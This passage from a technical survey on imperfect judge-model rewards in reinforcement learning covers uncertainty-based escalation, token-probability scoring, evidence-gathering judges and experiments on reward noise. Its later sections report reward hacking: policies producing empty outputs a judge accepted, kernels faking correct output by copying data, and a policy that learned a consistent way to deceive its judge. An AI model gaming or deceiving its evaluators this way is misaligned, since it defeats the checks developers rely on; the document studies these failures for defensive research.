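The matrix Σ summarizes the training pairs, and its values are small in directions that the training data covers well. The constant λ is 10. The uncertainty u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles the training data and rises for unfamiliar pairs. Two equally good responses can still have a low u. This is deliberate, because consulting a stronger judge would help little with a pair that people themselves disagree about.

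When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and the program converts the verdict into a reward difference of +2, 0 or −2. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other responses in its group, and is not divided by the standard deviation.

The uncertainty measure selects comparisons where a stronger judge improves accuracy more than it does on randomly chosen ones. On RM-Bench, a test with 11,943 pairs of responses, the reward model alone chose correctly on 68.0 percent of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 26.7 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 76.6 percent, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 73.5 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 88.1 percent when it judged every pair.

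For the training experiment, Xu and colleagues used 19,456 prompts with four responses each, which gave about 117,000 pairwise comparisons. The policy also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows its win rates on Arena-Hard and its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 25.40 |
| 6.6% most uncertain | 28.9 | 26.28 |
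| 6.4% at random | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| 9.0% most uncertain | 28.9 | 26.34 |
| 9.3% at random | 27.7 | 25.14 |
| 18.3% most uncertain | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| 17.5% at random | 28.5 | 25.98 |

Sending the judge uncertain pairs beat sending it random ones in every matched comparison on both tests. The advantage over never calling the judge is less certain. It was at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals extend about two points either way, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training seeds. Two of the random runs scored below the run with no judge calls on Arena-Hard, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the more accurate model. This may be chance, or it may come from mixing two scales, because every clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 counts as a difference of 2, however slight the preference.

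Each training batch had 1,536 comparisons and needed between 92 and 276 judge calls. That is manageable with four responses per prompt, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A step with 64 prompts and 32 responses each would have 31,744 pairs. Sending 6.6 to 18.3 percent of them to the judge would take about 2,100 to 5,800 calls, more than the 2,048 needed to score every response once. Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. On RM-Bench, with 26.7 percent of pairs escalated, the evaluation took 2,200 seconds when the escalated pairs were the uncertain ones and 1,979 seconds when they were random.

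Escalation can't correct errors that the reward model makes on familiar material. If the reward model's training data favoured long answers, a comparison between a long and a short answer may look familiar and never reach the stronger judge. That judge also writes its verdict as a label that the program has to extract, so its output needs the same format checks as any other judge's.

### Scoring from token probabilities

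A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and a program can read those probabilities instead of the token itself. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this to calculate a judge's expected score:

score = sum over all levels of (probability of the level × its value)

If a judge gives a response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the expected score is 4.4. A second response might get a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, for an expected score of 4.1. A parser that reads only the most likely token would give both responses a 4. Kwok and colleagues use a scale of 20 levels, each represented by a letter so that it is a single token. They average the expected scores over several criteria and repeated evaluations.

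On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a command line, an ordinary judge tied 26.7 percent of the pairs with one evaluation per comparison, while the expected scores produced no ties. The expected scores ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74.7 percent of the time with one evaluation and 77.5 percent with sixteen. Averaging K independent evaluations divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged, so a judge that consistently overrates confident answers will still overrate them when sixteen evaluations are averaged.

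Removing ties can harm training because it turns some harmless ties into wrong preferences. In one example with 100 repeated comparisons, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. Expected scores on the same scale preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. Expected scores are more informative on average, but in GRPO even a tiny wrong preference can produce a large advantage.

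Kwok and colleagues also used the method in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for a correct answer and the right format. They added a score for the reasoning, based on comparisons between the responses in a group. The extra score lets the policy learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. Over three seeds, the policy reached the same accuracy in about 10 percent fewer training steps.

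This gain is modest and doesn't account for the judge's running time. In the benchmark tests, Kwok and colleagues used three criteria and eight repetitions, or 24 evaluations per comparison. At that setting, the judge could easily take more time than the saved steps. The baseline also had no judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether expected scores train a policy better than parsed scores do.

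Reading probabilities rules out scores outside the scale and totals that don't match their parts. Other faults remain:

- The call can still time out, and a long analysis can still break off before the judge reaches the score.
- The judge may put most of its probability on tokens that aren't levels at all. If the top level of 20 has a probability of 0.3 and the rest goes to ordinary words, the formula gives 6 out of 20. A reward verifier could catch this by adding up the probabilities of the permitted levels and rejecting a low total.
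- The score can still contradict the judge's reasoning.
- Preference cycles remain possible, because the judge scores two responses together and may score a response differently beside another opponent.

The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for those models.

### Gathering evidence before the verdict

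Sometimes the judge cannot give a reliable score because it lacks the evidence. For example, an agent editing a document may not have saved the file, even though the final screenshot looks right. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge inspect the computer before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

The judge first reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria and marks each as met, failed or uncertain. If no criterion has failed and at least one is uncertain, a second model, the probe, looks for the missing evidence in the live environment. The probe can take up to 15 steps, and the judge may call it twice. For a task that required notes on every slide, the trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide without notes, since one such slide proves failure. GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, asked for a comparison of every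 slide and reached no verdict.

Wang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning and left the probe unchanged. A program that checks the result of each task supplied the correct verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unparseable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Under these rewards, using a probe that would make the judge's verdict certain earns 0.7. Deciding at once earns 1.7q − 0.7 on average, where q is the judge's chance of being right. The judge should therefore use such a probe whenever q is below about 82 percent.

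The penalty of −1 also applies when the program that checks the task returns no result, so the judge is penalized for an infrastructure failure even if its verdict was right. When the judge in turn rewards an agent, every verdict other than success counts as 0, so an unresolved or unparseable judgment has the same effect as a failed task. VeriCUA reduces the number of such judgments but still scores the remaining ones as 0.

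Training raised a four-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the true outcome from 73.7 to 82.0 percent on OSWorld, the desktop tasks on which it trained. Agreement rose less in new environments, by 4.0 points on mobile tasks and 1.25 points on web tasks. Across all three, the trained judge averaged 74.1 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.4 with two example sets of criteria, and used roughly half as many probe tokens. When Wang and colleagues disabled the probe, agreement on OSWorld fell to 74.1 percent. This drop probably overstates the value of the probe's evidence, because the judge had learned to request a check by answering "uncertain", which counts as wrong.

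They then used the judge's verdicts to train an agent with GRPO. The agent had four attempts at each of 280 tasks, and the table shows the share it solved at least once.

| Source of the reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43.93% |
| Judge with a prompt only | 45.71% |
| Trained judge | 47.14% |

The gain from training the judge was four tasks out of 280, too few to rule out chance. In the records of the two runs, the trained judge missed fewer successes, with a false-negative rate of 4.6 percent instead of 10.0, and left 0.4 percent of verdicts unresolved instead of 1.9. But it disagreed with the true outcome in 18.6 percent of cases. Missed successes and unresolved verdicts explain at most 5 points of that, so at least 13 percent of its verdicts must have credited an agent that had failed. The judge called the probe in only about 4 percent of cases, so it accepted most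 of these failures without probing.

### Comparison with filtering

None of these experiments included a run that masked doubtful rewards or dropped their groups, so they show how each method compares with training on uncorrected or cheaper rewards, but not whether it works better than filtering. The methods differ in cost and in what a developer has to know beforehand.

| Method | Extra computation | What the developer needs | Errors that depend on the response |
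|---|---|---|---|
| Masking invalid rewards | Almost none | Rules that define a valid output | Leaves gaps where the judge often fails |
| Statistical correction | None, or a small model for appeals | One or both error rates | Remain if the correction uses average rates |
| Escalation | Stronger judge on 6.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs | An uncertainty measure that predicts errors | Reduced if the responses look unfamiliar |
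| Token probabilities | One judge call per repetition | Access to the probabilities | Remain, because averaging keeps the bias |
| Gathering evidence | Up to 30 probe steps per verdict | True outcomes to train the judge | Reduced if the probe can reach the evidence |

A format check could also decide when to use one of the more compute-intensive methods. If 8 percent of judge outputs are invalid in a step with 2,048 responses, sending only those responses to a stronger judge would take 164 calls. Unlike a simple retry, this could help with responses for which the first judge always gives invalid output. It would not catch scores that are valid but wrong, because detecting those requires a measure like u or a random sample of appeals.

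Statistical correction is easier for missing scores than for wrong ones, because the program can detect which scores are missing. In the earlier example, the judge can score a detailed answer only 70 percent of the time, so an answer worth 0.9 averages 0.63 when failures are recorded as 0. If the program divides each valid score by 0.7 and still records failures as 0, the answer gets either 1.29 or 0, and the average is 0.9 again. GRPO would not cancel this correction, because the divisor differs between responses.

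The program would have to estimate that 70 percent separately for each kind of response, for example by having the judge score a sample of them several times. An average over the whole batch would leave the bias against detailed answers in place. The corrected rewards also become very noisy when valid scores are rare, because a score with a 5 percent chance of being valid would be multiplied by 20. If the judge never returns a score for some kind of response, there is nothing to multiply, so the reward has to come from a different judge or from new evidence.

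## Experiments on how much reward error training tolerates

Retries, corrections and second judges take computation, and a developer could leave them out if the policy learned just as well from faulty rewards. Some experiments suggest that it often does, but in others a small share of wrong rewards lowers the policy's performance by several points. These experiments either compare judges of different quality or corrupt correct rewards on purpose, so they test the value of a reward verifier only indirectly.

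### Judges of different quality

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used 12 different judges to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were medical conversations from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench. Each task has a rubric, with 11 to 18 criteria on average. The judge answered yes or no for each criterion, with at most three criteria per call, and GRPO compared responses in groups of eight.

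Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the finished policies. They also served as the reference for measuring each judge's agreement, using an F1 score. F1 is high only if a judge marks as met most of the criteria that the reference does, and few others. The table shows results for eight of the judges on the harder HealthBench tasks.

| Judge | Agreement (F1) | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
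|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | no completed run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Before training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Eleven of the 12 judges improved the 8B policy, and those with better agreement often improved it only slightly more. Price didn't predict the gain well either. Gemma 4 26B produced one of the two best policies, and its grading cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. But no policy was trained on Opus's scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have produced a better one.

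Plesner and colleagues conclude that agreement is informative but does not reliably identify the best judge. That conclusion depends heavily on one judge, Qwen3-8B. The correlation between F1 and the 8B policy's score on these tasks is 0.27 across all 12 judges, but 0.82 without Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so small gaps, such as the one between 0.28 and 0.29, mean little.

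The judge LFM2 24B agreed with the reference on only 52 percent of criteria, barely better than chance, yet the 8B policy trained with it still improved from 0.16 to 0.21. Some of the improvement under the other judges may therefore have depended little on how accurate their verdicts were. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

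Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which training tolerated less error. The judges in these tests compared answers with a reference, and those with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made a policy worse than it was before training. Most judges in the rubric experiments were no more accurate than that, but their accuracy was measured on single criteria. A rubric reward combines about a dozen verdicts, so scattered mistakes partly cancel, whereas one mistake reverses a reward that consists of a single verdict on the final answer.

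### How often the judges gave no verdict

Before choosing the 12 judges, Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models and recorded how often each failed to give a verdict within three attempts. Ten of the 12 gave a verdict on every criterion. The other two, GPT oss 120B and Qwen3-8B, missed 2.7 percent and 8.2 percent. Among the models they did not select, an NVIDIA version of Llama 3.3 missed 21.8 percent, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B missed 99.1 percent.

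A filter for missing verdicts would therefore remove little with many current models. But the screening covered only about 110 criteria, and a judge that gives no verdict on 2 percent of criteria would have roughly a one in ten chance of answering them all. Even that low a failure rate would leave verdicts missing in many groups during a full run.

The Qwen3-8B judge had the highest failure rate of the 12. Apart from the nearly random LFM2, which harmed the two smaller policies, it was the only judge that left policies of all three sizes clearly worse or no better than before training. Its agreement score did not reveal the failures because the screening calculated agreement only from the criteria a judge answered. If failures affected whole calls at random, an 8.2 percent failure rate would leave about 31 percent of responses and 95 percent of groups with at least one missing verdict.

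Plesner and colleagues could not determine why these runs failed, but they saw that the policies' responses grew slowly or hardly at all. Zero-filling could produce that pattern if the judge failed mostly on long responses, because the policy would then receive more reward for short ones. Testing this explanation would require the failure rate by response length and a record of how the training program counted missing verdicts, but the paper includes neither. Random failures alone probably didn't cause the problem, because policies in other experiments learned well despite more frequent errors.

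### Flipping rewards on purpose

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) added errors to the rewards at known rates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four responses to each. A program compared each answer with a key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For a random share of the problems, it then swapped 1 and 0 for all four responses.

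With rewards flipped on 40 percent of problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. Training failed with rewards flipped on 50 percent of problems, because the reward then carries no information about correctness.

This result is weaker evidence of noise tolerance than it seems, because Qwen2.5-7B also improved with a reward that did not depend on the answer. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to", and its accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent before declining as the responses became too long to finish. They conclude that the model had already learned most of the necessary mathematics before this training, which mainly taught it to reason step by step. If so, the model needed very little correct information to do well in the run with 40 percent flips.

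The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. To avoid this contamination, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but training became unstable with random rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

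In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly and did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 percent of problems. At that rate, correct answers still get higher rewards on average, so in theory the model should learn more slowly, not collapse.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model can already do the task. Random rewards improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of reasoning problem they already did well, but helped neither on harder logic puzzles. Developers who want to teach a policy something new therefore can't count on the tolerance for reward errors that Qwen shows in mathematics.

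In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues replaced the answer key with reward models and trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended requests. GPT-4o compared the trained policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with an 85 percent accurate reward model led the one trained with a 75 percent accurate model by a net 4 percentage points, or eight questions, which could be chance. The policy trained with a 65 percent accurate reward model was clearly worse.

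### Scattered errors and whole-group errors

The flips in the mathematics experiment affected every response to a problem, but when a judge's output breaks off, usually only one response loses its score. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares the two patterns. The researchers used GRPO to train policies on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 responses per problem. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests a response passes. The table shows the best reward on held-out problems, as a percentage, when they flipped 10 percent of the results in four patterns.

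| What the program flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results across a group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Each test result separately | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors shared by the group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and errors in individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Gupta and Joshi put the upper figure at 4.7. The runs with individual errors used only one or two seeds.

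Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips more thoroughly, training Qwen3-8B with three to six seeds at each flip rate. Late in training, the average reward stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the best reward fell by 8.3 points. The confidence intervals at the lower rates include larger losses, such as 2.9 points at 20 percent.

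Flipping a whole group turns every reward r in it into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If 10 percent of groups are flipped, the other 90 percent are exactly right, and the average advantage keeps its correct sign and 80 percent of its original size. If 10 percent of individual responses are flipped instead, only 19 percent of groups of 16 remain intact (0.9¹⁶), and the flips also change which responses rank above others.

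The difference is greatest when the policy solves a problem every time. Sixteen correct responses have equal rewards, so their advantages are all 0, and they stay at 0 if every reward is flipped. Flipping one reward gives that response an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 an advantage of +0.26 each, although all 16 are equally good. Each response is equally likely to be flipped, so these false advantages average to zero over many groups, but they make every update noisier. This probably explains part of the gap in the table, but, as Plesner and colleagues caution, it doesn't prove which pattern leads to a better policy.

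Scattered flips did more harm in these GRPO runs than Lv and colleagues had expected. They had thought the flips would do little harm beyond slowing the learning. That may be true of PPO, which compares each response with a learned prediction of its reward, so a wrong reward doesn't directly shift the advantages of the rest of the group.

Scattered flips are the closer model of scattered judge failures, but they shrink the average reward gap between good and bad responses twice as much as random zero-filling at the same rate, because flips also turn 0s into 1s. At a 10 percent rate, flips shrink the gap by 20 percent and zero-filling shrinks it by 10 percent.

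### What an outage would do

When a judge's server goes down, every response in a group may lose its score. Filling in the missing scores with zeros resembles a whole-group error, except that it makes the rewards equal instead of reversing them. Plesner and colleagues came close to testing this when they varied the false-negative and false-positive rates separately. A false-negative event failed every test for every response in the group, as zero-filling would in an outage.

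In one run, false-negative events affected 50 percent of groups and false-positive events affected 5 percent. Half of the groups then had equal test rewards, and 2.5 percent had reversed ones. The best reward was 89.6 percent, almost the same as the 90.0 percent average for clean training. The policy also received a small penalty whenever it failed to produce a code block, even in the affected groups. A program can check for a code block without the judge, so this penalty could also apply during a real outage.

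This suggests that random outages mainly waste the computation spent on the affected responses. The evidence comes from one run on short programming problems. An outage that always affected the same prompts would leave the policy without training on them.

The same runs also give a rough measure of how much results vary by chance. Swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged, so the results should match, but the best rewards in swapped pairs differed by as much as 2.6 points. The losses of 3.0 to 4.6 points from scattered flips are only moderately larger than that.

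Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best reward was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a four-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward fell to 65.2 percent by the end of training while the judge's own scores rose. The recovered code tries to extract a JSON object from a malformed reply and counts the test as failed if it can't. A failed request gets a reward of 0. The paper reports no failure rates, so it is unknown how much these zeros affected the results.

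### Masking truncated responses

The closest tested analogue of masking involves responses cut off by the token limit. Gupta and Joshi cite reports that penalizing these responses added noise in DAPO, a reinforcement-learning system, and that masking them helped AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, a mathematics and coding model, only when the limit was short.

A likely reason is that the length limit changes which responses get cut off. Many responses cut off by a short limit would have reached the right answer, whereas those cut off by a long limit have more often started repeating themselves or lost track of the problem, so penalizing them is more accurate.

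Suppose the average reward in a group is 0.5, and ignore the division by the standard deviation. If 60 percent of truncated responses would have been correct, their average advantage should be +0.1. Masking gives them 0 and zero-filling gives them −0.5, so masking is much closer. If only 5 percent would have been correct, their average advantage should be −0.45, and zero-filling is closer. For a truncated response's own advantage, masking is the better approximation whenever the response's expected reward is more than half the group's average.

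The same rule applies when the judge fails. If it is equally likely to fail on any response, the expected reward of an affected response is the group's average, so masking is the better choice. If it fails mainly on rambling answers, their expected reward may be less than half the average, and zero would be more accurate. A developer can find out which case applies by having people or a more reliable judge score a sample of the responses on which the training judge failed.

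Masking can also remove most of the training data if the policy drifts towards responses that trigger it. In the PRBench runs by Plesner and colleagues, the average response grew to about 4,900 tokens, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end, 35 to 96 percent of responses were truncated, depending on the run. In the financial run with GPT oss 120B as the judge, the truncated share rose from 9 to 96 percent. Masking truncated responses would have removed almost all of that run's training data by the end, so a program that masks should report the masked share at every step.

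### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of error as the same. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right or wrong, and systematic if something else about the response also matters, for instance a keyword or the way the answer is formatted. Training can teach a policy to use or drop such a feature, but the policy can't influence a random error.

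Random errors mostly slow learning. The flips in the programming experiments were especially easy to tolerate because the program drew new ones each time a problem came up. Over 260 steps with 48 problems each, the policy saw each problem about 33 times, so a later reward could offset a misleading one. If a judge always breaks off on the same long source passage, the error recurs each time and later rewards for that passage can't offset it.

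Errors that recur each time a question is scored do lasting damage even if the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. They argue that this result does not contradict the experiments in which policies tolerated many random flips, because these wrong keys repeatedly reward the same mistakes.

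When an error withholds reward from a particular kind of response, the policy learns to avoid that kind. In one cited experiment, a checker rejected answers in English and the policy began to answer in Chinese. Zero-filling would similarly push the policy away from tables or code if the judge often failed on responses that contained them.

The most dangerous errors are those that grant reward and that the policy can trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. A reward verifier can introduce such an error if it turns an invalid judge output into a higher reward than a bad response deserves. This could happen with a fallback of 0.5, a range check that clips an oversized score to full marks, or a missing verdict on a criterion that subtracts points.

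False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives, even when errors are random. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, training with correct rewards reached a final score of 20.8. Training with mostly false negatives reached 16.0, compared with 14.6 for mostly false positives at the same signal strength. This favours zero-filling over a generous fallback when failures are random and every criterion adds points.

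The training setup also affects how much reward error training tolerates. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random reward flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the task. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but no clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the noise alone may not explain the whole loss.

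Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A developer who trains another model on essays or medical advice scored by a judge model has little direct evidence about how much reward error training will tolerate.

### What a direct ablation would compare

The training program can detect a failed parse, but no format check could catch an injected flip, because a flipped reward looks like any other number. The flip experiments measure the harm from errors that reach the optimiser. They cannot measure how much of that harm a reward verifier prevents or the drawbacks of its remedy, and the verifier's value depends on both.

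A direct ablation would again compare zero-filling with masking, with and without retries, but on a judge's natural failures instead of artificial ones. It would also need a control for the loss of data that records zeros for the failures and masks an equal number of randomly chosen valid responses. If masking failures beats zero-filling, the control would show how much the smaller group size offsets the benefit of removing the false zeros. For each failure, the experimenters should record the response's length and an independent quality rating. A judge like Qwen3-8B, with an 8.2 percent failure rate, would be a good candidate, especially because the cause of its poor training results remains unknown.

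Before training anything, the experimenters could recalculate the advantages under each rule using the judge's outputs from one existing run. This would show how many responses change from a positive to a negative advantage, and whether those responses are mostly good or bad. If almost none change, a full experiment is unlikely to find a difference.

The full experiment would need many seeds to detect a small effect. In the clean Qwen3-8B programming runs, the best reward had a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference would therefore take about 16 runs per rule, or about 1,000 GPU-hours at roughly 64 GPU-hours per run. Three or four runs per rule would be enough to detect a 3-point difference, so it makes sense to start with a judge that fails often.

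## Training runs in which faulty rewards reached the policy

Nobody deliberately introduces the errors in an ordinary training run, so developers have to notice them from odd results. Published accounts describe training programs that recorded missing verdicts as rewards, an error that a validity check can catch. They also describe bad responses that received correctly formatted rewards, which pass every format check.

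### Infrastructure failures in the iCoder-27B run

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes iCoder-27B, a model that writes hardware designs and kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. An AI agent chose and ran the experiments, following procedures that people had written. The reinforcement-learning stage used 13,212 tasks. The training program ran each response and computed the reward from the result. A hardware design got 1 if it passed the official tests and 0 if it failed. A kernel got a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether it compiled, gave the right output and ran fast enough.

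Sometimes the test system broke before it had evaluated the response. Compilers crashed, simulations timed out and requests got lost. For one benchmark, the test program tried to open a missing input file. For another, the simulator was the wrong version and supported different language features. These failures were scored as zero, so the policy was learning from the test system's failures as if they were its own. It was also hard to tell the cause from the scores, because a broken test system looked the same as a type of task the model could not do.

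The program also made the opposite mistake. Some tests ended without a verdict, and the program counted them as passes because they gave no failure message. It now gives a hardware design a reward of 1 only if the tests explicitly confirm that the design works.

To deal with missing verdicts, the agent drew up a closed list of infrastructure failures. A failure on the list leads to a retry, and any other failure counts against the response. If there is still no verdict, the program records −1, which lies outside the legitimate range of 0 to 1. For each group, let mᵢ be 1 if response i has a reward in that range and 0 if it has the marker. The advantages are then

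N = Σ mᵢ

μ = (1/N) Σ mᵢrᵢ

σ² = (1/(N − 1)) Σ mᵢ(rᵢ − μ)²

Aᵢ = mᵢ(rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The program also divides the loss by N, the number of valid responses. If a group has at most one valid reward, all its advantages are 0. The run had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a group without any valid rewards adds nothing to the update.

The marker works only if the code that computes the advantages recognizes it. Suppose two of six hardware designs pass, three fail and one gets no verdict.

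| Handling of the missing verdict | Passed | Failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | +1.10 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Recorded as 0 | +1.29 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| −1 used as a reward | +1.11 | −0.22 | −1.55 |

If the program wrongly treats the marker as a reward, the untested design gets the largest penalty in the group, and the failed designs get only a small one.

Between steps 20 and 160, the average reward rose from 0.295 to 0.446, and the average success rate across six sets of tests rose from 45.8 to 54.3 percent. These figures are for the whole recipe, which also changed the rewards, the choice of tasks and the length limits. Yang and colleagues did not report a comparison run without masking or the share of responses that had no verdict, so how much masking contributed is unknown.

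### What carries over to a judge model

The masking formulas work equally well with a judge, because they use only the rewards and the marker. The rule for which failures the program may mask is harder to apply to a judge. In the iCoder-27B system, a failure qualifies only if it is on the list and a trusted part of the system reports it. Nothing the policy writes can trigger the marker. If poor responses could cause a masked failure, masking would protect them from being penalized.

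If a connection to the judge is refused, a program can safely mask the failure after a retry. But when a judgment breaks off or does not parse, something in the response may have caused it, so these failures need their own category in the records.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes a system without this protection. If a response to a mathematics problem does not follow the required format, the program leaves it out of the gradient computation, even if the answer is correct. This is meant to withhold the reward, but it also removes any penalty. The policy can break the format itself, and may then be penalized less for a wrong answer than if it had followed the format.

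The requirement for an explicit pass also applies to judges. A parser that marks a response correct unless it finds a word such as "incorrect" would give full marks whenever the judgment breaks off before the verdict.

### Empty answers that a judge accepted

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems. Training collapsed with five of ten random seeds. In most of these runs, the policy settled within about 170 steps on writing empty outputs, which the judge accepted. A check of the judge's output would have found nothing wrong, because each verdict was a valid yes.

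A developer who trained only once would have had a one in two chance of missing the problem. With three seeds, the chance that none collapsed would still have been one in eight.

Checking for empty responses before judging would have caught the 88 percent of false positives that were empty. The program can give an empty response a score of 0 without calling the judge, as NVIDIA's tutorial does. But the other 12 percent would still have reached the judge, and the policy might have learned to produce more of those instead.

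As a different remedy, the experimenters trained the judge to reject outputs known to fool it. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the new training prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. However, a new search found further outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

The iCoder-27B run needed response checks even though it had no judge. Some kernels gave the right output by copying data or leaving the work to existing software instead of doing the required computation. The program now checks for these tricks and gives 0 to any response that uses one, even if its output is correct.

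The first version of this check applied the same rule to every task, so it rejected genuine solutions on a benchmark that allows a response to replace only part of the original program. A response check can therefore cause false negatives of its own if its rules do not fit the task.

### What a second judge can detect

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score directly. The reference judge was a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which rated responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these ratings, and trained the reasoning judges on the text of its reasoning as well. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps, with eight responses per prompt. The reference judge scored the resulting policies on 1,000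 held-out prompts.

The reasoning judges had trouble with the output format at first. After learning from examples, they produced faulty outputs, such as endless repetition, 5 to 10 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for an invalid score reduced this to less than 1 percent. If failures were independent, the share of groups of eight outputs with at least one failure would fall from 34–57 percent to less than 8 percent. Training a judge before freezing it can therefore prevent many of the failures that a reward verifier would otherwise have to handle.

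Valid scores did not prevent reward hacking. Most policies trained with judges that gave no reasoning eventually received the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it took longer with the larger ones. A second judge was enough to reveal the problem here, and it had to score only responses to the held-out prompts at intervals, which takes far less computation than scoring every response in training.

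Measuring the judges' agreement with the reference judge beforehand would not have predicted which policies would fail this test. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the policies trained on its scores kept earning higher scores from the reference judge.

Those rising scores were misleading too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found it had learned a consistent way to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The reference judge's prompt already contained rules against this. The researchers tried several stricter versions, but the judge still did not detect the manipulation.

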